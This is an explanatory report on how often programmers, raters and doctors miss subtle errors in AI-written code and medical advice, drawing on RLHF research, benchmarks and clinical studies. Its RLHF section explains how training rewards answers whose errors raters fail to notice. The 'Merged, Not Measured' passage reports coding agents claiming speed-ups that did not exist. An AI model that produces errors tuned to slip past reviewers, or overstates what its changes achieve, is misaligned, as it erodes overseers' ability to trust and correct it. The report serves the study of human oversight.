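# How well people detect subtle errors in expert-level AI answers

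## How is a missed error defined and measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write code, medical advice and scientific explanations that used to require a trained person. They still make mistakes, and people remain one of the main checks on them. Programmers read the code before using it, doctors read the advice, and paid raters score answers to help developers train the next model. Researchers who study error detection measure how many of the mistakes these people notice. They focus mainly on subtle errors, which leave an answer looking right even to someone who knows enough to see the problem.

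Suppose someone asks for Python code that sets up three empty lists, and a model answers with `[[]] * 3`. Python displays the result as `[[], [], []]`, which looks correct, but the expression creates a single inner list and three references to it. Appending 3 to the first list therefore changes all three, giving `[[3], [3], [3]]`. The Python documentation's *Sequence Types* page includes a warning to newcomers about this case and gives a form that works, `[[] for i in range(3)]`. The mistake is common enough that *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models repair code, has a category for it, "List Multiplication Surprise". A reviewer who knows the rule can still miss the mistake, since the code runs without an error.

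A reviewer is any person who checks a model's output. Raters are reviewers whom a company pays to judge outputs for training or testing, and experts are reviewers who work in the field concerned. Raters' oversights have the widest effect because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model writes several answers to a request and raters mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward therefore tracks approval, and reflects truth only as far as raters can recognise it. If raters prefer the answer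 with the shared list, training makes the model more likely to write it again. Raters' random slips partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the effect of an error type that most raters miss does not. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that trainers have more trouble spotting ChatGPT's mistakes as those mistakes become subtler. RLHF is no longer the only method of this kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes a newer one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Raters still matter most for tasks where no program can do so.

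### The measures, with a worked example

To score a reviewer, researchers need a ground truth, meaning an answer key or verified verdict against which to compare the reviewer's judgment. A miss is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts as right, and the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that get accepted. Recall is the other side of the same number, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags as wrong. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors. (Some papers call a miss a "false positive", because they count acceptance as the positive verdict. Others use the same words for a false alarm.)

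In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong. The reviewer catches 80 of the wrong answers and also flags 40 of the 800 correct ones. The right-hand column below shows the results for an equally skilled reviewer and a better model, which gets only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong.

| | 200 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 120 | 12 |
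| Correct answers flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Correct answers accepted | 760 | 931 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 93.9% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 14.0% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 13.6% | 1.3% |

The reviewer is 84% accurate but misses 60% of the errors, and 120 of the 880 accepted answers are wrong. In the right-hand column, accuracy rises to 93.9% although the reviewer is no better at detecting errors. Accepting all 1,000 answers unread would give an accuracy of 98% in that column. Six in seven flags there are mistaken, which gives whoever receives them a good reason to stop reading them.

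Agreement between raters has the same weakness. Two people who each flagged 57 of the 1,000 answers at random would agree on about 89% of them, because both accept nearly everything. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues compared crowdworkers' scores for machine-written news summaries with scores from developers of summarisation systems, which they took as ground truth. On consistency, meaning whether the source article supports every statement in the summary, the developers found 9.6% of summaries unacceptable. When crowdworkers called a summary acceptable, they were right 90% of the time. But they caught only 17% of the unacceptable summaries, and only 8% of the summaries they flagged were unacceptable, slightly worse than flagging at random. The published figures imply an overall accuracy, or agreement with the developers,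 of around 72%, even though the crowdworkers' flags carried no information.

Recall alone can mislead too, since a reviewer who rejects everything has perfect recall. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, deals with this by splitting performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging. With *H* for recall and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

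*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*) and *c* = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The reviewer in the table has a *d′* of about 1.39 and a *c* of about 0.95, and the positive *c* means a reluctance to flag. Give the same reviewer a neutral criterion of zero and leave *d′* alone. Recall rises to 76%, so that of the 200 errors only 49 get through instead of 120. False alarms rise from 40 to about 195, and accuracy drops from 84% to 76%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a miss costs, and in a drug-dosing answer it may cost a great deal more than a second look.

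Reviewers' criteria can shift without a measurable change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had AI help that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the *c* scale, so they made a different mix of mistakes. Participants with more task knowledge had better sensitivity but showed no difference in criterion. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so these findings may not apply to specialists reading technical answers.

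Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five AI models approved or rejected restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Together, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations in every condition. One model also rejected 58% of the good ones, and 96% when each recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks behind it.

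### Where the ground truth comes from

Faults in the ground truth affect all of these numbers. Most datasets record only whether a final answer is right, which is of little help in studying how people find flaws. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried to provide more detail in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of five datasets of long worked answers in which experts have either confirmed that the reasoning holds or marked what is wrong with it.

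| Dataset | Contents | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4 answers | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | The models' own mistakes, though half the arguments defend a wrong answer on instruction |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science questions with right and wrong solutions | Planted: drafted by GPT-4, mostly reworked by experts |
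| Modified TheoremQA | 95 mathematics, science and finance problems, each with a right and a wrong solution | Planted by GPT-4, checked by hand |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems with a proposed program and arguments for and against it | Planted by GPT-4, confirmed by tests |

Building these sets exposed trouble with every usual source of ground truth, and the longer version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), records it in useful detail.

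Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are the most objective source of verdicts on code. However, they catch only the errors that those inputs trigger. For example, a test that checks whether `[[]] * 3` yields three empty lists will pass, even though all three are the same list and changing one changes them all. In Python650, tests backed the original labels, and two programmers then judged each program independently. On 32 problems, the programmers disagreed with each other or both contradicted the original label. A computer science lecturer settled those cases, and the team dropped two problems because the output depended on the Python interpreter used.

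An answer key can be wrong, or right for one country and wrong for another. Two clinicians answered each Adversarial MedQA question, spending a median of 29 minutes and using the internet if they wished. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither reached the official answer. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly UK-trained doctors may have followed different practice from the American exam. *FindTheFlaws* does not settle the cause and excludes these questions as unreliable. The selection of questions probably added to the problem, because 80% were ones where GPT-4's answer differed from the key, and selecting for disagreement tends to pick up the key's errors as well as the model's. If the 97 had been kept, a doctor with sound judgment could have been marked as missing errors or raising false alarms for disagreeing with a bad key.

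Answer keys also don't show whether the reasoning is sound. Four of the corrupted TheoremQA solutions reached the right answer by accident, despite significant calculation errors. In Python650, annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that had reached the correct verdict on the program. Scoring against a key that records only the verdict would count a reviewer's valid objection to such an argument as a false alarm.

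Panels of experts with plenty of time come closest to judging the reasoning itself, but the experts often disagree. In the surgical part of CELS, two doctors read 2,383 sentences. Both found fault with 598 of them, and only one found fault with another 479. *FindTheFlaws* labels these split cases "ambiguous" and leaves them out of the scoring. This is sensible if the aim is clean labels, but it also removes many of the sentences where a competent reader might miss an error, so the miss rate on the remaining sentences is likely to be too low.

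Experts' verdicts also depend on what they expect. Partway through the medical study, the researchers began telling the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. For the clinician who had worked on every question, agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. These rates barely changed for the other clinicians, who divided the second opinions among themselves.

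### Planted and natural errors

A natural error is one the model made itself, and a planted error is one that researchers inserted on purpose. Researchers know where a planted error is, so they can say definitely whether a reviewer found it. They know about a natural error only if somebody has already found it. In the earlier example, a reviewer caught 80 of 200 errors. If a study builds its test set from those 80, it leaves out the other 120, and the test is easier for the next reviewer than real work would be.

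*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compares planted and natural errors directly. The research on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes comments on flaws in code, used both bugs that contractors had edited into ChatGPT's programs and natural bugs that raters had caught earlier. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. This is roughly what we would expect from how the bugs were selected, because the contractors were trying to be subtle and the natural bugs had all been caught once. The result doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to find in general, because the comparison leaves out natural bugs that nobody caught.

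Planted errors can also differ in kind from the errors AI makes. Software engineers have long used automatic tools that plant bugs by making small changes to a program. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* compared the default changes in two such tools with its own catalogue of bug types and found that they mostly altered conditions and arithmetic. One of these changes roughly matches the list-multiplication bug, but many other kinds of bug have no match, including calls to functions that do not exist and clashes between library versions. People and language models can plant a wider range of errors, but their instructions influence what they produce. For GPQA Diamond Plus, experts were asked for flaws that could fool a non-expert with internet access. For Python650, the team deliberately kept planted bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice. Recchia and colleagues accept that some artificiality is unavoidable.

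A miss rate on planted errors is good evidence for comparing reviewers, or one reviewer with and without help, on the same material. It is a much weaker estimate of how many errors people miss in ordinary use, and it is hard to know whether it is too high or too low. The proportion of wrong answers also matters. Half the programs in Python650 contain a bug, and people who expect that many may well read more suspiciously than people who expect a bug in one program out of fifty.

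### Judging, choosing and locating

Studies that report "error detection" may use quite different tasks. In some, reviewers see one answer and judge whether it is right. In others, they see two and choose the better one, as in RLHF comparisons. In a third type, they have to point out the flaw.

Picking the correct answer from a pair is easier than judging a single answer, and scores on the two tasks are not interchangeable. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the reviewer from the worked example, who misses 60% of errors when judging answers singly, would pick the correct answer from a right-and-wrong pair about 84% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time. A rater comparing two answers doesn't have to decide how much doubt is enough to call one wrong. The rater can also choose correctly because the better answer is clearer, without noticing any error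 in the other, and if both answers are wrong, the choice doesn't show whether the rater detected either error. Choosing can still be difficult. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to choose between two programs for a competition problem, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, without running the code. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

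Locating the flaw is the strictest test. Chen and colleagues count a "right-reason hit" only when the reviewer names the requirement that the recommendation broke, and their AI reviewers did so in 98% of catches. In the harder material of Recchia and colleagues, a single clinician working through the reliable Adversarial MedQA questions identified the same flaw as the reference annotation in only 34% of the flawed answers, against 80% for the best AI model. On the simpler question of whether each answer was right, the clinician's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.55. This calculation treats *correct* answers as the thing to detect, so a clinician who accepted every answer would have scored 0.44 with a miss rate of 100%.

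Low scores for locating flaws partly reflect the scoring. An AI model decided whether a reviewer's description and the reference expert's referred to the same flaw, and a reviewer who found a real problem that the expert had not mentioned got no credit. On Python650, human experts matched the reference account of the flaw 60% of the time when an argument reached the wrong verdict about a program, but 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict and misidentified the bug. The scoring alone can't easily explain this gap. Recchia and colleagues examined the failures and found that people and models alike often overlooked subtle errors in arguments whose conclusion was correct.

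## How often do programmers miss bugs in AI-written code?

In a small early study, programmers failed to spot 39% of wrong answers, even though code should be one of the easier kinds of AI output to check, because programmers can run it if they doubt it. Larger and more recent studies mostly measure other things, such as where reviewers look, which changes they reject, or how long faults stay in a project, so they are weaker evidence about missed bugs than they might appear.

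### Two early studies

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They checked its answers against the site's accepted answers and official documentation, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer catches automatically because they stop a program from running. Faulty logic accounted for 48% and misuse of a library or function for 39%.

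Twelve people (seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer) then judged a sample of the answers. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, rating ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer without knowing which was which. They could run the code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow, and all of them tested at least one answer. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight sampled questions incorrectly. Participants failed to identify the wrong answers 39% of the time.

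That figure rests on a few dozen judgements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and a half. Participants had only four minutes per question to check two answers, which probably raised the miss rate. But one of the two answers was written by a human, and four participants said they compared them, which may have helped them catch errors that someone using ChatGPT alone would miss. Six participants blamed their misses on a lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, but a study this small could have detected only a very strong link.

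In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues studied people using AI-written code in their own work. Their 47 participants, two-thirds of them undergraduates and 15% professionals, had up to two hours for a series of short programming tasks related to security. Everyone could run code and search the web, and 33 randomly assigned participants could also query Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The Codex group produced secure code less often than the control group on four of the five tasks in the analysis. When adding a record to a database, for example, 36% of the Codex group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into an input field.

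One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. A participant asked Codex for this, received code that checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, and accepted it. The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes that check, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the file is outside `/safedir`. Only 12% of the Codex group wrote a secure version of this function, compared with 29% of the control group.

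The overall effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. After the researchers controlled for experience and security training and corrected for multiple tests, the difference between the groups was not significant on any single task. When they pooled the tasks, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

On every task, the Codex group also rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the Codex group, people who got the file task wrong rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people who got it right. We can't calculate a miss rate from the study, because we would need to know how many flaws in Codex's suggestions each participant saw and how many they rejected.

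Programmers who work without AI can also be overconfident in their code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote code for encrypted connections in Java and for OAuth, a system for granting one service access to an account on another. They knew the researchers would check the code's security. Nobody's code was fully secure, with or without an AI assistant, yet most participants said they were confident in it. On the OAuth task, five people working alone and two with AI help recognised that their code was insecure.

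### More recent experiments

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how 32 software practitioners reviewed code. They came from 20 organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of around 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file and no tests. The researchers had planted faults in the files and labelled some passages of the code as AI-generated, although people had written all of it. The same passages appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

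Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Khojah and colleagues did not score how many faults people found, and told participants so in advance, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. They cite earlier work in which reviewers who looked at buggy lines for longer also found more bugs, though the extra time may not have been the cause.

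Another recent experiment tested people who know the code well. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR paid four maintainers from three established Python projects by the hour to review 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers decide whether to merge. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting good changes. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, except that they could not run the projects' tests and could ignore missing tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

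The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR estimated that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, of which the maintainers approved only 68%. Their objections to the AI-written changes ranged from poor style to code that did not fix the original problem.

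These are rejections, so they don't measure how many bugs the maintainers missed. Measuring that would require checking the changes they approved for faults that both they and the tests missed. The AI models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

Some figures on how often unaided reviewers miss bugs come from experiments with other aims. These include figures for contractors in the CriticGPT research and for students who judged AI-written solutions to programming problems from the APPS collection.

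### What happens in real projects

Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work over many steps, now submit large numbers of pull requests to public projects on GitHub. These give researchers far more material than any experiment and let them compare how projects treat changes written by agents and by people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) counts how many of the merged pull requests written with the agent Claude Code went in exactly as first submitted. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) looks at who merged the pull requests, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looks at who reviewed them, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracks which merged changes later needed a fix.

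| Measure | Agent-written | Human-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged without revision | 54.9% | 58.5% | *On the Use of Agentic Coding* |
| Merged by the person who submitted it | 77.5% | 57.6% | *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* |
| Examined only by the developer behind it | 40.1% | 21.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Followed by a verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |

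In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests showed no round of feedback and no edits by a reviewer, an even higher figure on a related measure. A change merged without revision may have been correct, so the lack of revision doesn't show that nobody checked it properly. Human-written changes also go through unrevised slightly more often than Claude Code's, so the pattern isn't specific to AI.

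Pull request records don't reliably show whether anybody read the code. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the agent-written pull requests with any recorded review had reviews only from AI agents. But maintainers can read a change without commenting, so a person may have looked at some of these too.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who set the agent to work is counted as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer is counted as the author.

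Later fixes are better evidence of missed bugs, since they show that a project accepted a change with something wrong in it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that repaired a specific earlier change. They used an AI model to judge most cases, after checking it against human verdicts. Within the same projects, agent-written changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing such a fix (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This could mean that agents submit more faulty changes, that reviewers miss more of the faults in them, or both.

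Even a perfect count of later fixes would show only what share of accepted changes were faulty. The miss rate, which is the share of faulty changes that reviewers accepted, also depends on how many faulty changes they rejected. Suppose 45 of 1,000 merged changes are faulty. Reviewers missed half of the faulty changes if they rejected another 45, but only a tenth if they rejected another 405. Real counts are also incomplete, because a bug that nobody notices never gets fixed.

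The same problem affects *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), although its verdicts are more objective. The researchers ran 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Nine either made no significant improvement or made the software slower. Maintainers had accepted all nine, but the result doesn't show how many equally useless changes they had rejected.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) followed faults for longer and on a much larger scale. The researchers collected about 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 projects. They ran static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without executing it, on the files before and after each commit, and found 484,366 issues that the commits had introduced. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project.

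The 22.7% figure doesn't mean that reviewers missed that share of the bugs. About 89% of the issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. A maintainer may well notice one and decide it isn't worth fixing. An issue can also disappear unnoticed, such as when someone rewrites the surrounding code for another reason. The researchers checked a sample of the issues by hand and found that about one in seven wasn't a real issue. Static analysis also can't recognise many of the subtlest errors, such as a valid formula that answers the wrong question.

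In Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, the coding agent Devin added a line that used an undefined variable, `cache`, so the line would fail whenever it ran. The error stayed in the project for 42 days before a maintainer fixed it. Either a reviewer missed a fairly plain error, or nobody reviewed that line.

### Why AI-written code is hard to check

Missed bugs in AI-written code have four common explanations: reviewers lack the understanding that comes from writing the code, the code looks clean, it passes its tests, and there is a lot of it. All four are plausible, but much of their support comes from practitioners' opinions. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, and treated the claims in them as hypotheses for others to test.

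Someone writing the function that is supposed to open files only inside `/safedir` has to work out what "inside" means, and may discover the problem with `..` along the way. A reviewer starts with a finished check that closely resembles the request. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that writing code has a built-in safeguard, because people who don't understand a system usually can't make a working change to it. A reviewer can approve a working change while wrongly believing that they understand it. He draws on psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers, but applying this to code is his own inference.

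Some indirect evidence supports this view. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure solutions in the Codex group differed substantially from anything the model had suggested. Participants who solved the file task securely tended to already know how to resolve a path to its true location, or learned it while searching the web. But people who know more about security are also more likely to edit insecure code, so the editing itself may not have made the difference. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who said that misunderstood requirements and omitted edge cases were among the hardest bugs to diagnose. This makes sense, because noticing an omission requires some idea of what should be there. None of these studies directly compares people who wrote a piece of code with people who only read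 it.

The second explanation is that AI-written code looks right even when it is wrong. Spinellis argues that reviewers can often catch a colleague's slip by thinking about the problem differently, whereas a language model's mistakes appear in plausible code. Seven of the 12 participants in the Stack Overflow study said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had led them to believe wrong answers. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents duplicated existing code more often than people did, but reviewers reacted with less anger and disgust. The researchers interpret this as a blind spot, though reviewers may equally have seen the duplication and not minded it. None of these studies tested the explanation properly by showing people the same bug in tidy and untidy code.

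Passing tests could reassure reviewers too. If a programmer tests the `/safedir` function with one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder, it will behave correctly both times. One of Perry and colleagues' participants tested an AI-written function for signing messages and submitted it when the tests passed, although the function was insecure. Khojah and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when the change was labelled as machine-written.

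However, reviewers can look at tests without being misled by them. METR told its maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, and the maintainers still objected to many of the changes. *Merged, Not Measured* reports no detectable link between whether a performance fix included a test and whether maintainers merged it. In most of the merged fixes, the new tests couldn't show that the fix had worked, because they also passed on the old code.

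Finally, a bad line is presumably harder to find among hundreds of others, and research from before coding agents linked the size and spread of a change to how well reviewers find defects. The evidence is mixed on whether agents submit larger changes than people. Among pull requests meant to improve performance, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) reports a median of 130.5 changed lines for agents and 81 for people. But *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which covers more than 31,000 agent-written pull requests of all kinds, reports no significant difference in changed lines, and agents typically changed three files while people changed four.

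Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a given project, an agent-written pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of later needing a verified fix. Reviewers could be missing a larger share of the bugs in pull requests with more commits, or those pull requests could contain more bugs to begin with.

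## How often do doctors miss errors in AI-written medical advice?

In a simulation of one everyday task, answering patients' messages, primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted replies. Doctors have to judge medical advice by what they know about the condition and the patient, because they can't test it the way programmers can run code. They were better at resisting wrong AI output in some other studies, mainly where they reached their own conclusion before seeing the AI's.

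### Replies to patients' messages

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors reply to messages from patients on online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor sends it, edits it or discards it. Biro, Handley and colleagues simulated this process in a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* study. They asked 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

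One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. These errors could leave a patient unsure which drug to take or without a currently recommended vaccine dose. The other two errors were more dangerous. One draft did not treat a patient's description of signs of a possible blood clot as urgent, although a clot can travel to the lungs and kill. The other offered general remarks about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood and which can be fatal without prompt treatment.

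In a study of 20 physicians reviewing AI-written drafts, at least 13 missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the one involving diabetic ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician caught all four.

Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that monitored only whether doctors edit their drafts would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

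In a survey after the task, 19 of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 called them trustworthy and 15 called them safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had sent at least one faulty reply.

The study is small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and four errors are too few to show which kinds physicians miss most often. The study also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. Some of the 15 who missed the diabetic ketoacidosis might have overlooked it without an AI draft, so we can't tell how many misses the drafts caused.

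### What AI drafts get wrong

Researchers chose and planted those four errors. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI models get wrong on their own. The researchers trained models on almost all of 146,000 portal conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system. They then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to 700 test messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

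In the study covered by Dartmouth's news story *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, clinicians wrote the replies in all 146,000 conversations, and the hospital network did not let the models handle live messages. The study therefore shows what AI models tend to write but can't show which errors doctors miss. The news story incorrectly describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft responses.

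The drafts differed from clinicians' replies mostly in purpose. The table gives the estimated share of replies that contained each element. The AI column shows the average for three models that were given minimal instructions and are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

| Element of the reply | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
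| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |

The models went straight to an explanation and a plan when a clinician would often ask a question. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

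The stomach-virus draft in the simulation has the same flaw. Everything it says about stomach viruses could be true, but it leaves out diabetes, and the doctor has to notice the omission. The practitioners who named omitted edge cases among the hardest bugs to diagnose described much the same difficulty in code.

But a draft that differs from the clinician's reply isn't necessarily wrong. Seegmiller and colleagues asked three clinicians to answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. By their measure, this would have saved the second clinician only 24% of the editing. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, would have saved 26%. Clinicians disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the AI on what to tell patients, which makes it hard to establish a single correct reply to messages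 like these.

The best evidence on drafts that clinicians actually received comes from Stanford Health Care. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected AI drafts from October 2024 to January 2025, and a physician checked 100 of them against the patients' records. The physician found at least one error in 57 drafts. Of these, 54 had faulty clinical reasoning, a broad category that includes recommendations that break the clinic's own procedures. Sixteen drafts had problems with communication or readability.

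The error rate among all drafts is probably lower than 57%, because the Stanford team drew half of its 100 drafts from those an automated checker had already flagged, whereas a basic version of the checker flagged only 22% of a larger sample. The team's archive contains the replies that clinicians finally sent, so somebody could count how many errors remained after the clinicians' review. That would give a miss rate from real practice, but the team's aim was to build and test the checker.

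Fewer errors may get through in practice than in the simulation, where more than a third of physicians sent each faulty draft untouched. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and almost always needed to edit the ones they did use. A doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, but the pilots don't show that clinicians recognised the errors. They may have rejected drafts for being too long or for sounding wrong.

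### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Doctors also use AI to help diagnose patients. Here they don't have to approve a text, but the AI's conclusion can still influence theirs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this influence.

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could also use their usual reference sources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The other 22 received the advice unmodified.

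The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning, described in the trial's advance registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025). For each case, physicians would name three possible diagnoses, with the findings that supported and opposed each one, then choose a leading diagnosis and propose up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point. Findings, next steps and the leading diagnosis earned one point for a partly correct or reasonable answer and two for the best answer. Three physicians marked the responses without knowing which advice each participant had received, and the researchers converted the points into percentages.

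| Average score | Unmodified advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was twice as large. For the leading diagnosis, that would be about 29 points using the raw averages and 37 using the adjusted figures. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

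The trial is good evidence that wrong advice makes trained doctors' diagnoses worse, but it doesn't measure how often doctors miss the AI's errors. As in Perry and colleagues' Codex experiment, the results don't show how many flawed suggestions each participant saw and rejected. A physician could choose the wrong diagnosis without opening the advice, or spot the AI's error and still lose points for weak next steps. Physicians given unmodified advice also lost points.

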